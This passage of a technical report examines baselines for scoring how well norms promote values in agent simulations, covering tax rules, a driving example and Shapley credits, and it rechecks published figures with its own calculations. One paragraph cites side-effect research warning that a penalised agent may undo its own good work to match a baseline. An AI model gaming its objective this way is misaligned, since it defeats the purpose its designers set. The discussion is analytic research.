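A designer can rank five taxes by how well they promote one value without a baseline, provided all five are simulated from the same starting state, because subtracting the same baseline from every score doesn't change their order. She does need a baseline to find out whether any of the taxes is better than no tax, which of two values gained more, or whether a tax works better in one city than in another.

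### Two opposite errors

The step-change form gives 0 to a norm that keeps the world in its best possible state, because nothing changes. In the driving example from Barez and Torr, the norm "always drive slow" scores 0 for safety because the car is safe from start to finish, and a norm that kept the car in a wrecked state would also score 0.

Comparing each norm with a world without it separates these cases. Suppose that without a speed rule, a car drives fast and crashes within two steps, with changes of −0.2 and −0.4. The world without the rule scores −0.30, so "always drive slow" has a relative alignment of +0.30. If the car would have driven slowly anyway, the rule makes no difference and its relative alignment is 0. Now suppose that a rule stops someone from repairing a wrecked car, which would have been a change of +0.6 in the first of two steps. The rule scores 0 and the world without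 it scores 0.30, so the rule's relative alignment is −0.30 (own calculation).

Barez and Torr compare slow driving only with another norm, "drive fast when safe", and don't say how the car would drive without either. They score the second norm at about −0.22, which can't be reproduced from the steps they print. They mention four possible paths but show only one, from safe to unsafe to accident, which averages −0.30. If the car can also stay safe or stay unsafe for a step, there are four two-step paths, which average −0.125 with equal weights and −0.19 with the printed transition probabilities (own calculation).

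The score of 0 for slow driving isn't certain either. The printed probability that a slow car stays safe is 0.9, and the example doesn't give an outcome for the remaining 0.1. If the car became unsafe in those cases, slow driving would score −0.02 over one step (own calculation).

The final-state form has the opposite error. Its score includes whatever was good or bad about the society at the start. A norm that did nothing in a society with a grade of 0.34 would score 0.34 and count as aligned. A norm that raised a society from −0.9 to −0.1 would score −0.1 and count as misaligned, even though it improved the society.

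### Gains in the tax model

The optimal tax rules show how much the starting point can matter. Montes and Sierra give scores for each set of rules and for a baseline in which nobody's wealth changes. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the gain as a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score of 1.

| Rules optimised for | Score | Baseline | Gain | Share of possible gain |
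|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 92% |
| Fairness | 0.93 | −0.59 | 1.52 | 96% |
| Product rule | 0.66 | −0.22 | 0.88 | 72% |

The equality rules do slightly better on their own value than the fairness rules do on theirs when measured by final state, but the fairness rules do far better when measured by gain. The society starts fairly equal by the standard of the state function, with an average Gini index of 0.33, and the equality rules lower the index to 0.025. The fairness rules raise the number of the ten evaders who are in the poorest group from about two to an average of 9.65 (own calculation).

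The size of each gain depends on the scale the designer chose, so the larger gain doesn't prove that the fairness rules achieved more of anything people care about. If equality were graded as $1-GI$ instead of $1-2\,GI$, its gain would be half as large, although the taxes and their results would be the same. Its share of the possible gain would still be 92%, because the new scale halves both the gain and the room for improvement (own calculation). Measured by this share, the two sets of rules are almost level.

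Using gains could also change which compromise a designer prefers. The rules with the highest minimum score reach 0.74 on both values, but their gains over the baseline are 0.40 on equality and 1.33 on fairness. Choosing the rules with the highest minimum gain would instead give more equality and less fairness (own calculation).

### A frozen world and an unregulated one

For the baseline in the table, Montes and Sierra set every tax rate, the detection rate and the fine to zero, and give each wealth group a fifth of the common fund. Nobody pays into the fund, so nobody receives anything, and the last state is the same as the first. They recommend that baselines in general leave the starting state unchanged on every possible path. The baseline score is then the grade of the starting state.

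In an unregulated world, the norm is absent but everything else continues. People still work, trade and move house, and some of these activities affect equality. In their 2021 paper, Montes and Sierra blur the distinction between this world and one that doesn't change. They say that the baseline should reflect a lack of regulation, but they also require it to keep the state unchanged. In 2022 they describe the baseline more accurately as a lack of evolution.

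The two baselines can lead to very different conclusions. In the first row below, equality is already improving, and the norm improves it a little more. In the second, equality is declining, and the norm slows the decline (own calculation):

| Start | Without the norm | With the norm | Gain over frozen world | Gain over unregulated world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

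In the first society, two thirds of the gain over the frozen world would have happened without the norm. In the second, comparison with the frozen world makes a helpful norm look harmful.

The two baselines are the same in the tax model only because wealth moves solely through taxes, fines and payments from the fund. Montes and Sierra say that without regulation, agents can in principle exchange money as they see fit, but the baseline includes no such exchanges. If trading raised the Gini index from 0.33 to 0.5, the unregulated world would end with an equality grade of 0. If the equality rules still reached a grade of 0.95 in a society with such trading, their gain would be 0.95 instead of 0.61 (own calculation).

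In other models, the world would change even if there were no rules. The players in the Prisoner's Dilemma earn money in every round, so only a 100% tax on every gain would keep them at zero. This extreme norm would also keep them perfectly equal. The incremental tax therefore appears to reduce equality when compared with the 100% tax, but it increases equality when compared with no tax.

The step-change form already uses the frozen baseline. When preferences are differences between grades, the intermediate steps cancel, so for a given number of steps the score depends only on the gain over the starting state. Slow driving scores 0 because the formula in effect compares the safe car with one that stays in its starting state. To compare the safe car with one that drives without the rule, a designer has to calculate a second score for driving without the rule and subtract it.

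The gain over an unregulated world also depends on the horizon. Suppose a society improves from 0 to 1 by 0.1 per step, and a norm doubles the speed. If we compare only final states, the norm gains 0.5 when the run ends at step 5 and nothing when it ends at step 10, because by then the society has reached 1 with or without the norm. Averaged over all ten steps, the gain is 0.25, because people under the norm spend more time in good states (own calculation). A designer who values earlier improvement should therefore not compare only the final states.

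### What happens when the norm is absent

Researchers who train artificial agents to avoid side effects have faced the same choice of baseline. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a test environment for such agents, weighs using the starting state against using the state that would have occurred if the agent had never acted. Using the starting state requires no extra computation, but it counts every natural change in the environment as a side effect of the agent's actions. The other option requires a second simulation. If chance affects the environment, one simulated run isn't enough, so the researchers compare a sample of outcomes with the agent's actions against a sample without them. A designer can likewise simulate many paths with and without a norm and compare the outcomes.

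Relative alignment avoids one problem from that field. *SafeLife 1.0* warns that penalizing an agent for departing from the world without the agent may encourage it to undo its own good work, since this returns the world to the baseline. Relative alignment rewards outcomes that are better than the baseline rather than close to it, so undoing an improvement lowers the score.

A third baseline, recomputed at every step, is what would happen if the agent did nothing for that step alone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it to avoid penalising an agent several times for a single action. For a norm, the equivalent would be to suspend it for one step at a time. This would credit slow driving with avoiding the unsafe state at every step, but never with avoiding the accident, because in the example a safe car needs two fast steps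 to crash. It would also leave out most of the benefit of a school programme, since suspending lessons for a month has little effect within that month.

"Doing nothing" can be hard to define. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that if inaction itself causes damage, an agent gets no penalty for causing the same damage. For a car, following the road would be a better default than doing nothing, but such defaults are difficult to define without referring to a particular task.

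Norms raise a similar difficulty. If a designer removes an income tax from a model, she has to decide whether the government also stops spending the revenue, raises another tax or borrows. She also has to predict how people would behave without the tax, because a baseline in which they keep their old habits can be as misleading as a score that ignores their response to a new norm. If the question is whether to replace an existing tax, that tax is a more useful baseline than no tax.

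The Barcelona poverty simulation measures changes in the Gini index against a baseline in which agents still work, eat and sleep but none of the six norms applies. This baseline isn't free of rules, because it keeps everything else the modellers assumed about Barcelona.

### Dividing the gain among single norms

Once a designer knows how much a set of norms gained, she may want to know which of them deserves the credit. Montes and Sierra divide the gain with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. For norm $n_i$ in a normative system $N$, it is

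$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{N'\subseteq N\setminus\{n_i\}}\frac{|N'|!\,(|N|-|N'|-1)!}{|N|!}\Big(\mathsf{Algn}_{N'\cup\{n_i\},v}-\mathsf{Algn}_{N',v}\Big).$$

The formula gives the change in the score when $n_i$ is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the norms one at a time. Leaving a norm out means setting its parameters to their baseline values.

Suppose a society scores 0.3 with neither inspections nor fines, 0.4 with inspections alone, 0.3 with fines alone (because nobody gets caught) and 0.6 with both. Inspections add 0.1 if they come first and 0.3 if they come second, so their credit is the average, 0.2. Fines add nothing if they come first and 0.2 if they come second, so their credit is 0.1. The credits add up to the total gain of 0.3 (own calculation). This always holds, because the changes in each order add up to the full system's score minus the baseline.

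Montes and Sierra considered whether the credits should add up to the score itself. That would require a baseline with a score of exactly 0. They don't know whether one exists in every model, and they argue that it would be hard to interpret, since it would contain just enough regulation to reach a neutral outcome. They publish these credits for the tax model, to which the last row adds the sums:

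| Norm | Equality rules | Fairness rules | Product-rule rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection rate | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |

For equality, the tax rates get 82% of the credit and redistribution almost none. Montes and Sierra conclude in the 2021 paper that the Gini index falls mostly when taxes are collected, before the money is paid back. They reason that paying everyone roughly the same amount shifts the whole distribution of wealth without narrowing it.

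But the Gini index divides the gaps between people by their average wealth, so an equal payment to everyone lowers it. For example, average honest agents from the five groups start with wealth of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the index among these five is 0.320. Collecting the taxes lowers it only to 0.315, and paying the fund back in equal shares then lowers it to 0.220, so most of the drop comes from the payments (own calculation).

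The redistribution norm gets so little credit because the baseline already shares the fund equally. Removing the norm only replaces the optimised shares with equal ones, which are similar, so the payments continue. Removing the taxes leaves almost nothing to pay out, so the taxes get the credit for both collecting the money and returning it.

The requirement of a frozen world doesn't settle which baseline shares to use. With no taxes and no fines the fund is empty, so any shares leave everyone's wealth unchanged, including a rule that gives the whole fund to the richest group. The following credits come from the first step of the equality rules, with only taxes and shares as norms and the same five agents (own calculation):

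| Baseline shares | Credit for tax rates | Credit for shares | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Everything to the richest group | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Both baselines are frozen and the total gain is the same, but almost all the credit moves from one norm to the other. Montes and Sierra acknowledge having no systematic method for finding a baseline. VALAWAI's later *Shapley calculator*, a program component that computes these credits, also requires baseline parameters that prevent the model from changing. Anyone who publishes such credits should therefore state the baseline value of every parameter and check whether other frozen baselines give similar results.

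A credit of zero can also be misleading. The tax rates get 0.00 under the product rule, but a zero shows that a norm has no effect only if adding norms never lowers the score, and Montes and Sierra find that it sometimes does here. The likely reason is the defect in the product rule: when fairness is negative, more equality lowers the combined grade. If taxes are added first, with nobody catching evaders, they make honest people more equal while the evaders grow rich, so the combined score falls. Taxes can raise the score if detection and fines are already in place, and the two effects would then cancel in the average.

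The product-rule credits sum to 0.83, but the published gain is 0.88, and rounding can explain at most 0.025 of the gap. The baseline of −0.22 is also doubtful. At the start, evaders are on average no richer or poorer than anyone else, so the expected combined grade is about 0.34 times −0.6, or −0.20. This differs from −0.22 by more than three standard errors for 500 paths. A baseline of −0.20 would make the gain 0.86, which is still slightly further from 0.83 than rounding allows (own calculation).
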